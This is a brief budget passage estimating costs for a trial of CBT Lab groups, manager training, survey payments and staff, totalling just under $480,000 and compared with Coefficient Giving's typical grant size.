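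The CBT Lab groups would cost roughly $90,000, at about $600 a place. Training 46 managers at $1,400 each would cost $64,000, and the survey payments would cost $74,000. Staff to run the trial and analyse the results would cost another $250,000, bringing the total to just under $480,000. That is about one and a half times Coefficient Giving's average grant in this area, which UC Santa Cruz puts at around $300,000.
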